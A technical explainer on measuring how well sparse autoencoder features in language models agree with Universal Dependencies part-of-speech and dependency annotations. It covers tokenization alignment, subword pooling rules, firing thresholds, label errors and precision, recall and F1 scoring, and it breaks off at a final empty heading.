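# Measuring agreement between sparse autoencoder features and treebank annotations

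## Sparse features, treebank labels and three meanings of agreement

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has an activation value on every token of text. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters, and some seem to respond to grammar. Researchers can test whether they do by using a treebank as an outside standard. A treebank is a collection of sentences in which every word has grammatical labels, usually ones that linguists assigned or corrected.

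Suppose a researcher reads the passages where a feature is most active and sees that it seems to respond to nouns. To check, the researcher runs the model over a treebank, records the feature's activation on every word, and compares the activations with the treebank's labels. The feature counts as firing on a word when its activation is above a stated threshold, usually zero. Precision is the share of the words it fires on that are nouns, and recall is the share of all nouns that it fires on.

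The examples that activate a feature most strongly are a poor guide to either share. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script in a small one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5, so anyone who read only the strongest examples would have thought the feature responded almost only to Arabic script.

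### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer every token has an activation vector, a long list of numbers from which the later layers compute the prediction of the next token. An SAE takes one such vector, x, and works in two steps. The encoder computes an activation value for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

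Here eᵢ is a direction belonging to the feature, cᵢ is an offset and b is a vector that all features share. The decoder then adds up the dictionary entries dᵢ, each weighted by its feature's activation, to approximate the original vector:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Training adjusts all these quantities to reduce the approximation's squared error. The number of features, m, usually far exceeds the length of x. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

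With a dictionary that large and no further constraint, the network could give each coordinate of x its own feature and leave the remaining features unused. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give this degenerate solution as the reason for requiring sparsity. Bricken and colleagues obtain sparsity with a penalty on the sum of the activations. Solinsky and Pakhomov use the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets all others to zero. A token typically has a few dozen active features, sometimes more. Under TopK, a feature can be set to zero merely because k other features were stronger on that token, so a zero is weaker evidence than it seems that the token lacks what the feature represents.

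Sparsity also means that most features are inactive on most tokens. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compares part-of-speech tags with an SAE for Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, and the SAE has 32 times as many features, 131,072. If 192 features may be active per token, for example, the average feature fires on about one token in 680. Few features are dead, though, since 130,246 fired at least once in the treebank.

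The SAE trains only on activation vectors, without grammatical labels, so its features need not match a linguist's categories.

### What Universal Dependencies supplies

The labels come from Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project that annotates many languages under one scheme. Its November 2025 release held 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. Every word gets one part-of-speech tag from a fixed list of 17, and no language may add to the list. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* sorts them into three classes:

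| Class | Tags |
|---|---|
| Open (new words join freely) | NOUN (common noun), PROPN (proper noun), VERB, ADJ (adjective), ADV (adverb), INTJ (interjection) |
| Closed (few members) | ADP (preposition or postposition), AUX (auxiliary), CCONJ (coordinating conjunction), SCONJ (subordinating conjunction), DET (determiner), NUM (numeral), PART (particle, such as "not"), PRON (pronoun) |
| Other | PUNCT (punctuation), SYM (symbol), X (anything else) |

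The second layer of annotation consists of dependency relations. Every word except the root depends on exactly one other word, its head, and a relation names the kind of link, such as nsubj for a subject, obj for an object or det for a determiner. The root is normally the main predicate, and the links form a tree. Universal Dependencies' *Universal Dependency Relations* lists 37 relations, which individual languages may divide further. For example, nsubj:pass marks the subject of a passive verb. Content words link directly to one another, while articles, prepositions and auxiliaries attach to the content word they accompany.

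Zeman (2026), in *Introduction to Dependency Grammar and Treebanks*, gives the full annotation of a short English sentence, "They buy and sell books."

| Word | Tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | PRON | buy | nsubj (subject) |
| buy | VERB | none | root |
| and | CCONJ | sell | cc (conjunction introducing the next item) |
| sell | VERB | buy | conj (item coordinated with an earlier one) |
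| books | NOUN | buy | obj (object) |
| . | PUNCT | buy | punct |

In this sentence, people both buy and sell books, but "books" is the object of "buy" alone because a word may have only one head. Zeman also shows the older Prague annotation of the Czech version, in which the conjunction is at the top of the tree and both verbs and the object attach to it. Both trees are valid, so a feature that tracked something real about coordination could agree with one scheme and disagree with the other.

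Some relations express less grammatical information than others. Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, concede that many of the links for coordination, fixed expressions, punctuation and similar cases are "technical devices" for fitting flat structures into a tree. The tags also depend on choices made in the guidelines. Version 2 extended AUX to copulas, so "is" in "this is a tree" is tagged AUX. A feature that fires on everything traditionally called a verb will therefore seem to make errors when a researcher scores it against VERB. Similarly, names are tagged PROPN, so a feature for nouns in general will lose precision against NOUN every time it fires on a name.

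Most of the evidence on tags comes from GUM, the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus, an English treebank that students build as coursework. It covers fiction, academic prose, news, legal text, speech and social media. The version that Bondielli and colleagues use has 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens. Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM* counts 256,739 syntactic words in the same text, because a form like "don't" is one token but two words, "do" and "n't". *GUM Corpus V12* (Zeldes, 2026) gives 291,056 tokens for a release that includes extra genres for out-of-domain testing.

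Researchers call these labels gold annotation, meaning that they serve as the correct answers in scoring. GUM's annotators assigned the relations by hand directly in the UD scheme, but they assigned the parts of speech in a different tagset, which a program converted into the 17 UD tags. Some labels depend on context, so a list of words cannot determine them. For example, seven verbs in the corpus, including "have", "do" and "get", are tagged AUX in some places and VERB in others.

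To match a common treebank label, an SAE feature has to fire far more often than average. Bondielli and colleagues report tag scores over 177,410 words, of which 29,289 (16.5%) are nouns. In my example setting of 192 active features per token, the average feature fires on one token in 680, which would be about 260 of those words. Even if all 260 were nouns, the feature would have found fewer than one noun in a hundred. A feature that matches NOUN has to fire more than a hundred times as often.

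### Three claims that pass as alignment

When researchers write that SAE features "align" with grammatical categories, they may mean any of three things.

- The one-feature claim: a single feature fires on the words that carry the label and on few others.
- The group claim: a small set of features does so jointly.
- The recoverability claim: a classifier that sees the activations of all the features can predict the label.

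A feature that matches a label is also a group of one, and a label that a small group predicts is recoverable from the whole dictionary. The implications do not run backwards. Take 100 words and an SAE with just two features, P and Q, whose activations are always 0 or 1:

| Words | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nouns | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 adjectives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 verbs | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 55 others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

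Neither feature matches NOUN. P fires on all 20 nouns but also on 10 adjectives, so a third of its firings are wrong, and Q never fires on a noun. But the rule "noun if P − Q exceeds 0.5" classifies all 100 words correctly, because subtracting Q rules out the adjectives. The same two features also perfectly recover the verbs (Q − P above 0.5) and the adjectives (P + Q above 1.5), although neither feature alone matches any of the three labels.

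The toy case also shows that the group claim is ambiguous. If "jointly" means that a classifier may weigh the features, P and Q form a group for NOUN. If it means that at least one feature in the group fires, as in coverage, then P alone covers every noun, and the adjectives it wrongly includes do not count against it. A claim of matching based on coverage therefore also needs a measure of false alarms.

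A label can be recoverable from the full set of features even when no small group of them matches it. For example, a dictionary might have one feature per word form, and a text might contain 2,000 equally common noun forms, none of which is ever used as another part of speech. The best single feature fires on 0.05% of the nouns, and the best ten together cover 0.5%. A classifier that puts a positive weight on all 2,000 noun features identifies every noun. But no feature in this dictionary represents nouns as a category, and the classifier could not identify a noun that was absent from its training data.

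There is a more general reason to expect recoverability. A linear classifier on the original activation vector computes a weighted sum, w · x. Substituting the SAE's approximation for x gives

w · x ≈ w · b + f₁(x)(w · d₁) + … + fₘ(x)(w · dₘ)

and the right-hand side is a weighted sum of feature activations. So whatever a linear classifier can read off the model's own activations, another can read off the features, provided the SAE's error does not happen to fall on the direction w. What the individual features respond to makes no difference. High recoverability is mostly news about the model; the one-feature and group claims are the ones that concern how the SAE has divided things up.

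The SAE may still represent a category when the one-feature claim fails. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two ways this can happen. In splitting, several features share one concept. In absorption, a specialised feature also carries the broader property, so a general noun feature might not fire on "dog" because a dog feature already supplies the noun information. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in a random sample, where their Arabic feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" and another Arabic-script feature fired on all five.

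For Llama-3-8B, Bondielli and colleagues defend recoverability and compact groups, and reject a one-to-one mapping between features and tags.

### Agreement and use

All three claims concern correlation between activations and labels, so none of them shows that the model uses the feature when it predicts the next word. An SAE learns from activations alone, and Bricken and colleagues point out that its features could in theory capture structure in the training text that is irrelevant to what the network does.

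Testing for use requires an intervention, which means changing the feature's activation, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the output changes as expected from the label. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran a similar test on grammatical number in Pythia-70M, a small open model, with prompts such as "the men in the park". When they removed the plural features from the subject noun, the model produced singular verbs ("is" instead of "are").

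In the same experiments, features for singular nouns steered the verb less effectively than features for plural ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a sign that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Only some of the features they found on plural nouns affected the verb when altered. The others could score well against a treebank's annotation of number and still play no part in choosing between "is" and "are", though they may matter for something else that the experiment did not measure.

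An SAE never rebuilds x exactly, so a researcher who intervenes by editing a feature and feeding the rebuilt vector back into the model changes x by the reconstruction error as well as by the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the edit's effect to the original x. For one feature whose activation goes from fᵢ to fᵢ′, that means replacing x with x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Even a clean edit with the expected result can mislead about what the model uses. The survey describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), who edited along a direction with two components. The first correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the second could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the signal from the first to the second, which changed the model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using. The opposite error is also possible,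 because removing a feature that the model does use may change nothing if another pathway does the same work.

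## Lining up feature activations with annotated words and relations

To score a feature against a treebank, a researcher builds a table with one row per annotated word, listing the word's labels and the feature's activation on it. The labels can be copied from the treebank, but the activations have to be matched to words because the model divides the same text into different units.

### From a sentence to a table

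A treebank file has one line per word, with the word's tag, its head and the relation between the two. Universal Dependencies' *Tokenization and Word Segmentation* gives the lines for "I don't like it." The contraction "don't" has a line of its own without labels, and the two words inside it follow on separate lines. Suppose the model's tokenizer cuts "don't" into "don" and "'t". Counting characters from 0, with each range ending just before its second number, the sentence looks like this:

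| Word | Characters | Overlapping pieces | Tag | Relation (head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–1 | I | PRON | nsubj (like) |
| do | 2–4 | don | AUX | aux (like) |
| n't | 4–7 | don, 't | PART | advmod (like) |
| like | 8–12 | like | VERB | root |
| it | 13–15 | it | PRON | obj (like) |
| . | 15–16 | . | PUNCT | punct (like) |

The researcher first restores the sentence as its author typed it, which is easy because treebank files usually mark the words that have no space after them. Joining the words with spaces would give "I do n't like it .", which the tokenizer would split differently from the original. The tokenizer splits the restored string into pieces, the model processes them, and the SAE computes every feature's activation on each piece. A script then uses character positions to assign each word all the pieces that overlap it. If a word has several pieces, a rule has to reduce their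 activations to one value.

Bondielli and colleagues take the leftmost piece that overlaps each word. In the table, that piece is "don" for both "do" and "n't", so the two rows have identical activations on every feature, even though "do" is tagged AUX and "n't" is tagged PART. A classifier that uses these activations must predict the same tag for both rows, so it will get at least one wrong. Taking the last overlapping piece separates the rows, because "n't" then gets "'t".

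English contractions are too rare to affect the alignment much. Splitting them adds less than 2% to GUM's token count, and a tokenizer that cuts "she'll" before the apostrophe makes the same split as the treebank. Some mismatches cannot be resolved by matching pieces to words. If the tokenizer keeps a question mark and a closing quotation mark together, one piece covers two annotated words. In German, "am" stands for "an" plus "dem", but "dem" does not appear in the written text. Universal Dependencies defines tags and relations only for words and describes any mapping to the tokens of the written text as heuristic.

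### Words in several pieces

Most English words are a single token, so their activations can be used directly. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) found that the tokenizers of two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, split 14% and 17% of English treebank words, but 67% and 53% of Finnish ones. The usual tokenization method keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones (*From Tokens to Words*, 2024), so "the" and "of" stay intact while many names, nouns and adjectives do not. A poor rule for assigning activations to split words therefore lowers the scores of open-class tags and hardly affects those of closed-class tags, which could create or widen a gap between the two classes.

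The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). Suppose that a feature for adjectives has activations of 0, 0, 0.6 and 3.2 on these pieces. Whether it fires on the word depends on the rule:

| Rule | Value for the word | Fires above 0? | Fires above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
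| Leftmost piece | 0 | no | no |
| Last piece | 3.2 | yes | yes |
| Mean | 0.95 | yes | no |
| Maximum | 3.2 | yes | yes |

Bondielli and colleagues use the leftmost piece of a word because the word's identity first becomes available to the model there, and because they worry that averaging would dilute the activations that carry the category. The choice is harmless when a word is a single piece. The first reason fails for "northeastern", whose leftmost piece is "n", because Llama models process text from left to right and the activation vector at "n" depends only on that letter and the text before it.

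Experiments on such models point to the last piece instead. *From Tokens to Words* finds that the representation of a whole word emerges there. *Token Erasure* reports that in the early layers of both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B, the last pieces of split words lose information about the individual pieces. Bondielli and colleagues use Llama-3-8B.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested the mechanism by intervention. They artificially split words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer keeps whole. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or". They then copied the output of one early attention layer, at the second piece, from successful runs into failed ones. On average, this moved the failed run's late-layer vector 53% of the way towards the successful run's word. So attention carries information from the first piece to the last,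 where the model composes the word. The same pattern held for words of up to six pieces, with the middle pieces relaying the information.

However, a feature that describes the whole word may not activate on its last piece. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model's predicted continuations included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A feature for adjectives or participles might well not activate on that "d".

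Which subword piece represents a word matters more for some labels than others. Ács and colleagues trained small classifiers on mBERT activations. Using the last piece instead of the first raised accuracy from 83.7% to 91.2% for the form of English verbs (finite, infinitive and so on) and from 33.0% to 90.7% for the case of Finnish nouns. Accuracy for English part-of-speech tags barely changed, from 95.5% to 95.7%. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compared the first and last pieces on a larger set of morphological tasks, and the last was better in 98% of them.

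In these bidirectional models, the first piece of a word can receive information from the pieces after it. That isn't possible in a left-to-right model like Llama, so the small difference for English tags is probably larger there.

Taking the maximum over a word's pieces avoids having to pick one, but the word then counts as a firing if the feature fires on any piece. Compared with any single-piece rule, this can only add firings. The correct ones raise recall, and the others are false alarms. For example, a pronoun feature that responds to the letters "he" would count as firing on the adjective "northeastern".

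Suppose a feature fires by accident on 2% of pieces, independently for each piece. Among 1,000 four-piece words that lack the label, the last-piece rule produces about 20 false alarms and the maximum produces about 78, since 1 − 0.98⁴ is 7.8%. With the maximum, the false alarm rate rises with the number of pieces, so even a feature that fired at random would seem to prefer labels whose words are long.

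The mean has the same defect when the threshold is zero. SAE activations are never negative, so the mean activation over several pieces is above zero exactly when the maximum is.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for individual neurons that track properties of text, and for some properties they averaged a neuron's activation over a whole passage. They point out that an average over French text cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns. Likewise, aggregating a feature's activations over a word cannot distinguish a feature for the whole word from a feature for one of its pieces.

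### The firing threshold

Bondielli and colleagues count any activation above zero as a firing, which treats the faintest activation and the strongest alike. Here is an invented feature scored on 200 nouns and 800 other words:

| Activation | Nouns | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 680 |
| above 0, up to 1 | 40 | 100 |
| above 1, up to 3 | 70 | 18 |
| above 3 | 50 | 2 |

With a threshold of zero, the feature fires on 160 nouns and 120 other words, so its precision is 57% and its recall is 80%. Raising the threshold to 1 increases precision to 86% and lowers recall to 60%. With a threshold of 3, precision is 96%, but recall is only 25%.

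Raising the threshold can never increase recall. It usually increases precision, as it did for the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. But if a feature fired moderately on all kinds of nouns and most strongly on a few verbs, a higher threshold would lower both precision and recall for nouns.

The choice of threshold also affects how a researcher interprets the feature. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron with high recall and low precision may represent something more general than the label, or several unrelated things. A neuron with high precision and low recall may represent something more specific. The invented feature looks too general for NOUN at a threshold of 0 and too specific at 3.

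Feature activations differ in scale, so a single threshold for the whole dictionary affects some features more than others. A threshold of 1 might remove every activation of one feature and leave another unchanged. A researcher can instead use the labels to choose a threshold for each feature, but the score then has to be computed on different sentences, or the thresholds will fit chance patterns in the sample.

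### Features for the first token

Some features fire on whatever token comes first in the input. Bondielli and colleagues found them using short test sentences such as "I see the dog". Because so many of these sentences begin with "I", a feature for the first position looks like a feature for pronouns. To check, they put "1." in front of each sentence and computed the activations again. In the example they report, all the features that had fired on "I" fired on the numeral "1" instead.

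The same features distort scores on ordinary text if the model processes each sentence separately, as in the pipeline of Bondielli and colleagues. GUM then has 14,353 first tokens, one per sentence, which make up 5.7% of the corpus. If 30% of the sentences began with a pronoun, a feature that fired only on first tokens, and on all of them, would have a precision of 30% for PRON. The base rate of PRON in the training data is 8.6%, so the feature would seem to be a weak but genuine pronoun detector.

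Longer inputs reduce the effect. Gurnee and colleagues merged the sentences of each document before running the model, which gave 1,438 sequences with 281,044 tokens in total, only 0.5% of which come first in a sequence. But merging also gives the model earlier sentences as context, which may change the activations on other tokens, so scores from merged and separate sentences are not strictly comparable. Leaving first tokens out of the score is simpler, but with separate sentences it discards many subjects and conjunctions. A researcher who has already found a promising feature can repeat the prefix test on it with little extra work.

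### Relations belong to pairs of words

A part-of-speech tag describes one word, so it fits into a table with one row per word. A dependency relation is harder to fit because it links two words, a dependent and its head. For example, Universal Dependencies' *nsubj:pass* writes the passive subject in "Dole was defeated by Clinton" as nsubj:pass(defeated, Dole), with the head first.

Treebank files store the relation on the dependent's line, next to the number of the head. The easy way to get a label for each word is to keep the relation's name and drop the number. *Counting trees* (2025) uses a sentence from GUM, "She stayed while I lit the fire." Its dependents get these labels:

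| Word | Label kept | Head dropped |
|---|---|---|
| She | nsubj | stayed |
| while | mark | lit |
| I | nsubj | lit |
| lit | advcl (adverbial clause) | stayed |
| the | det | fire |
| fire | obj | lit |

A feature that fires on "She" and "I" has perfect precision and recall for nsubj here. It might represent subjects or pronouns, since relations and tags overlap. Even if it represents subjects, the score gives no evidence that the model connects "I" with "lit" rather than with "stayed".

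Some sentences have two readings that differ only in the dropped head. In "the sister of the doctor who called", either the sister or the doctor may have called. The verb "called" is labeled acl:relcl (relative clause) in both readings, so both give the same table.

Gurnee and colleagues test 29 relations along with other properties, representing each relation as a yes-or-no label on single tokens. Bondielli and colleagues leave relations to future work.

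### Labels that depend on later words

For a left-to-right model, labelling the dependent has a second drawback. The word "report" is nsubj:pass in "The report was written in May" and nsubj in "The report criticised the minister". But the model has processed only "The report" when it computes the activation vector at "report", so that vector and the activation of every feature are the same in both sentences. No feature at that position can distinguish the two labels, however well the model handles passives.

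A feature can still reflect how likely a passive is, and this can pass for knowledge of the label. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* counts 1,448 passive subjects in the English Web Treebank (EWT), and Universal Dependencies counts 19,889 subjects labelled plain nsubj. About 7% of these subjects are therefore passive. The share is not the same for all kinds of word:

| Subject of a verb | nsubj:pass | nsubj | Share passive |
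|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 721 | 2,922 | 20% |
| Pronoun | 564 | 9,960 | 5% |

A feature that fired on every noun subject of a verb and nothing else would have 20% precision for passive subjects. That is about three times their share among all subjects, even though the feature would contain no information about the passive.

The problem also occurs outside passives. In "She knew the answer", "answer" is an object, but in "She knew the answer was wrong" it is the subject of a new clause. Some part-of-speech tags also depend on later words. In a sentence that begins "I have", "have" is an AUX if the next word is "finished" but a VERB if it is "a". Results from bidirectional models such as mBERT do not carry over here, because those models can use the whole sentence at every word.

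The researcher can score the feature at a later token, once the sentence has made the relation clear. Passive subjects in EWT are on average 3.8 words away from their verb, and 97% of them come before it. In GUM, the average distance between the passive auxiliary and its verb is 1.2 words, according to Universal Dependencies. The auxiliary therefore usually comes shortly before the verb, but it isn't enough to identify a passive, since "The report was" can continue with "long" as well as "written". The passive becomes clear only when the reader reaches "written".

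Because the distance varies from sentence to sentence, a fixed delay of three or four words will often miss the right token. Taking the maximum activation over a window of several tokens finds it more often, but causes the same kind of false alarms as taking the maximum over the tokens of a split word.

A model may store information about a word at a later token. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that fires on all passive verbs and on prepositions next to them. Scoring the neuron against the label "passive verb" counts those prepositions as false positives, but we would expect the neuron to fire on them if it helps the model predict what follows a passive verb.

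A relation can be scored at its head, so that "written" gets the label "has an nsubj:pass dependent". For subjects, this solves the problem of missing context, because the subject nearly always comes first and is already in the model's context at the head. According to Universal Dependencies, 1,427 of the 1,433 passive subjects in GUM come before their heads.

In English, an object usually comes after its verb. At "lit" the model has not yet reached "fire", so the dependent is the better place to score. A sensible general rule is to score at whichever of the two words comes second, though the relation can still be ambiguous there, because "She knew the answer" could continue with "was wrong", making "answer" a subject.

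The new label also changes what the test measures. "Has a passive subject" is close to "is a passive verb", which is a property of one word, and the score no longer depends on which noun is the subject.

**Scoring word pairs** keeps both ends of the relation. The table has one row for each ordered pair of words, with one as the dependent and the other as the head, and a row is positive if the treebank links them that way. Counting the full stop, "She stayed while I lit the fire." has 8 words and 56 ordered pairs, two of which are nsubj links. The base rate of nsubj is 2 in 8 in a table of words but 2 in 56 in a table of pairs, so precision scores from the two tables are not on the same scale.

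A pair also needs a rule for combining activations from two positions. Suppose feature A fires on "She" and "I", feature B fires on "stayed" and "lit", and the rule predicts a subject link wherever A fires on the dependent and B on the head. The rule finds both true links, but it also links "She" to "lit" and "I" to "stayed", so its precision is 50%. Although each feature matches its own kind of word perfectly, the two together do not show which subject goes with which verb.

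*Seeing Syntax* (2024) studies text encoders with DepProbe, a classifier that recovers the links using two matrices trained on the encoders' activation vectors. One matrix predicts a relation name for each word. The other maps the vectors into a space where the distance between two words approximates their distance in the dependency tree. DepProbe takes the word most likely to be the root and builds the tree down from it, giving every word a head and a label. Because the matrices combine many coordinates of the vectors, an equivalent classifier on SAE features would support the claim that relations can be recovered from the features, but not the claim that a single feature represents a relation.

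Pair scores also need a baseline for distance, because many heads are next to their dependents. A rule that attached every passive auxiliary to the following word, for example, would often be right. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores a probe separately on 41 relations and finds that the results depend mainly on how far apart the two words are and how varied the words in the relation are. A relation's frequency does not strictly determine its score.

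| Score taken at | Example of a positive row | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | "report": nsubj:pass | Matches the treebank file | Discards the head and may come too early |
| Later token | "written" or "in": follows a passive subject | More of the sentence is available | Needs a window, which adds false alarms |
| Head | "written": has a passive subject | Works when the dependent comes first | Discards the dependent |
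| Pair | "report" and "written": nsubj:pass | Keeps both words | Low base rate; needs a rule or trained probe to combine positions |

Scoring only the second word of each pair is a reasonable compromise for a first search through a large dictionary, because it needs one activation per row. Supporting a claim that the model represents the relation between the two words requires scoring them as a pair.

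### Errors in the labels

Even a perfect feature will disagree with a treebank wherever the treebank is wrong. "Gold" annotation involves varying amounts of human work. According to an older Universal Dependencies description of EWT, a single annotator assigned most of the dependencies, a second annotator worked on a limited portion, and the annotations were later corrected for consistency. The same description says the universal part-of-speech tags were mainly assigned automatically, with very limited correction by hand. Gurnee and colleagues list EWT as the source of their grammatical labels in their dataset table, but their text names the Penn Treebank.

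The English treebanks also come from different teams with different conversion programs, and Universal Dependencies' *UD for English* warns that some differences between them remain. A feature's score can therefore differ between treebanks even when the model treats the grammar the same way.

Published classifier results put a rough limit on random annotation errors. Ács and colleagues used the largest English treebank then available in UD, and their best classifier correctly predicted 96.4% of the tags in the test sample. No classifier could predict random errors, so they can affect only about 3.6% of the tags in that sample.

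The same annotation error rates reduce a feature's measured recall more for rare labels. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the words that deserve a label in a 100,000-word treebank, but the annotators miss 5% of those words and wrongly give the label to 0.1% of the others. If 16,500 words deserve the label, the feature scores 95% precision and 99.5% recall. If only 1,000 words deserve it, the annotators miss 50 words and add 99 wrong ones. Precision is still 95%, but recall falls to 91%, because the treebank has 1,049 words with the label and the feature fires on only 950 of them.

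These figures are a ceiling only if the tagging errors are independent of the feature. Automatic taggers tend to repeat their mistakes on particular words. If a tagger labelled every "like" as a preposition, a feature that detected the word "like" would have perfect precision for ADP, although a person would have tagged many of those words as verbs. Such errors raise the scores of features that track word forms, and the limit of 3.6% doesn't apply to them because a classifier can learn them.

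A researcher can estimate how much annotation errors affect the agreement score by checking a sample of rows by hand. The sample has to include rows where the feature and the treebank agree. If it contains only disagreements, each correction in the feature's favour raises the score, but the researcher never sees the rows where both are wrong.

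## Precision, recall and other scores for one feature and one label

When each word has one activation and one label, the words fall into four groups. A true positive (TP) has the label and makes the feature fire. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, makes the feature fire but lacks the label. A false negative (FN), or miss, has the label but does not make the feature fire. A true negative (TN) neither has the label nor makes the feature fire. The common scores are all computed from these four counts, at either one threshold or several.

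### Two candidates for a noun feature

Suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens contains 1,600 nouns, about the same share as in GUM. Feature A fires on 400 tokens, of which 380 are nouns. Feature B fires on 4,000 tokens, of which 1,520 are nouns.

| | A fires | A does not fire | B fires | B does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 nouns | 380 (TP) | 1,220 (FN) | 1,520 (TP) | 80 (FN) |
| 8,400 other tokens | 20 (FP) | 8,380 (TN) | 2,480 (FP) | 5,920 (TN) |

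The next table scores both features, along with two useless ones for comparison.

| Score | Formula | A | B | Never fires | Always fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.95 | 0.38 | undefined | 0.16 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Intersection over union | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.16 |
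| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all tokens | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(FN + TN)(TP + FN)(FP + TN)] | 0.44 | 0.49 | undefined | undefined |

A researcher who ranks features by precision or accuracy will pick A as "the noun feature", while one who uses any of the other scores will pick B.

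Accuracy is the least informative of these scores. A feature that never fires has an accuracy of 0.84, because 84% of the tokens are not nouns. Feature A scores only 0.04 higher, and feature B scores lower, although it fires on 95% of the nouns.

Balanced accuracy solves this problem by averaging the share of nouns on which the feature fires and the share of other tokens on which it does not. Both useless features then score 0.50. But B scores 0.83 even though 62% of its firings are wrong, because balanced accuracy divides its 2,480 false alarms by the 8,400 tokens that are not nouns rather than by its 4,000 firings.

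F1 does not use the true negatives. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. For A, the ordinary average is 0.59, but F1 is 0.38. An F1 score also needs a baseline for comparison, since a feature that always fires gets 0.28 here.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words with both a firing and a label, divided by the number with at least one of them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prove that IoU always ranks features in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU scores are lower, though, so the same feature looks worse in a paper that reports IoU than in one that reports F1.

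The correlation in the table, also known as the Matthews correlation coefficient, is between firing and label, each coded as 0 or 1. Gurnee and colleagues computed it alongside F1 for their neurons and found largely the same results. For A and B, the correlation gives the same order as F1 but a much smaller gap. Mutual information is also higher for B, at 0.19 bits against 0.10 for A.

### What unequal precision and recall suggest

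If part-of-speech tags do not map one-to-one onto features, as Bondielli and colleagues conclude, many of the best candidates for a tag will resemble A or B. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) found a feature like A when they searched the SAEs of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, for features that separate slang uses of a word, such as "fire" in "That movie was straight fire", from literal ones. The feature had a precision of 0.966, a recall of 0.240 and an F1 of 0.384, almost exactly A's scores. Other features fired on more than 85% of the slang tokens but had much lower precision.

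Gurnee and colleagues take high precision with low recall as a sign that a neuron responds to something narrower than the label. They found such a neuron when they searched Pythia-6.9B for verb neurons. It fired especially on infinitives, but not on passive verbs, plural root verbs or past participles in certain roles.

The same pattern may mean that the feature represents the whole category but often fails to fire. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. They used an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

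Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual activating texts, so the failures were not due to the quality of the new texts. One known cause of such failures is absorption by more specific features. Tian and colleagues also found that wider SAEs had less reliable features on average. A low recall for nouns may therefore be partly due to the dictionary's size, and would not show that the model lacks a general representation of nouns.

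A researcher can look for the cause of low recall by splitting the misses by kind of noun. If A fired on 90% of plural nouns and hardly any singular ones, it would be a plural-noun feature. If it fired on about 24% of every kind of noun, absorption or some other failure would be more likely.

Low precision with high recall suggests that a feature responds to something broader than the label or to a mixture of things. The passive-verb neuron in Pythia-6.9B has this pattern. So do all the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words such as "social security", and those neurons also fire on many unrelated phrases. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can count the false alarms by tag. B would look like a feature for nominal words in general if most of its 2,480 false alarms were proper nouns and pronouns, and like a mixture if they were scattered over all the tags.

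### Scores that use the strength of the activation

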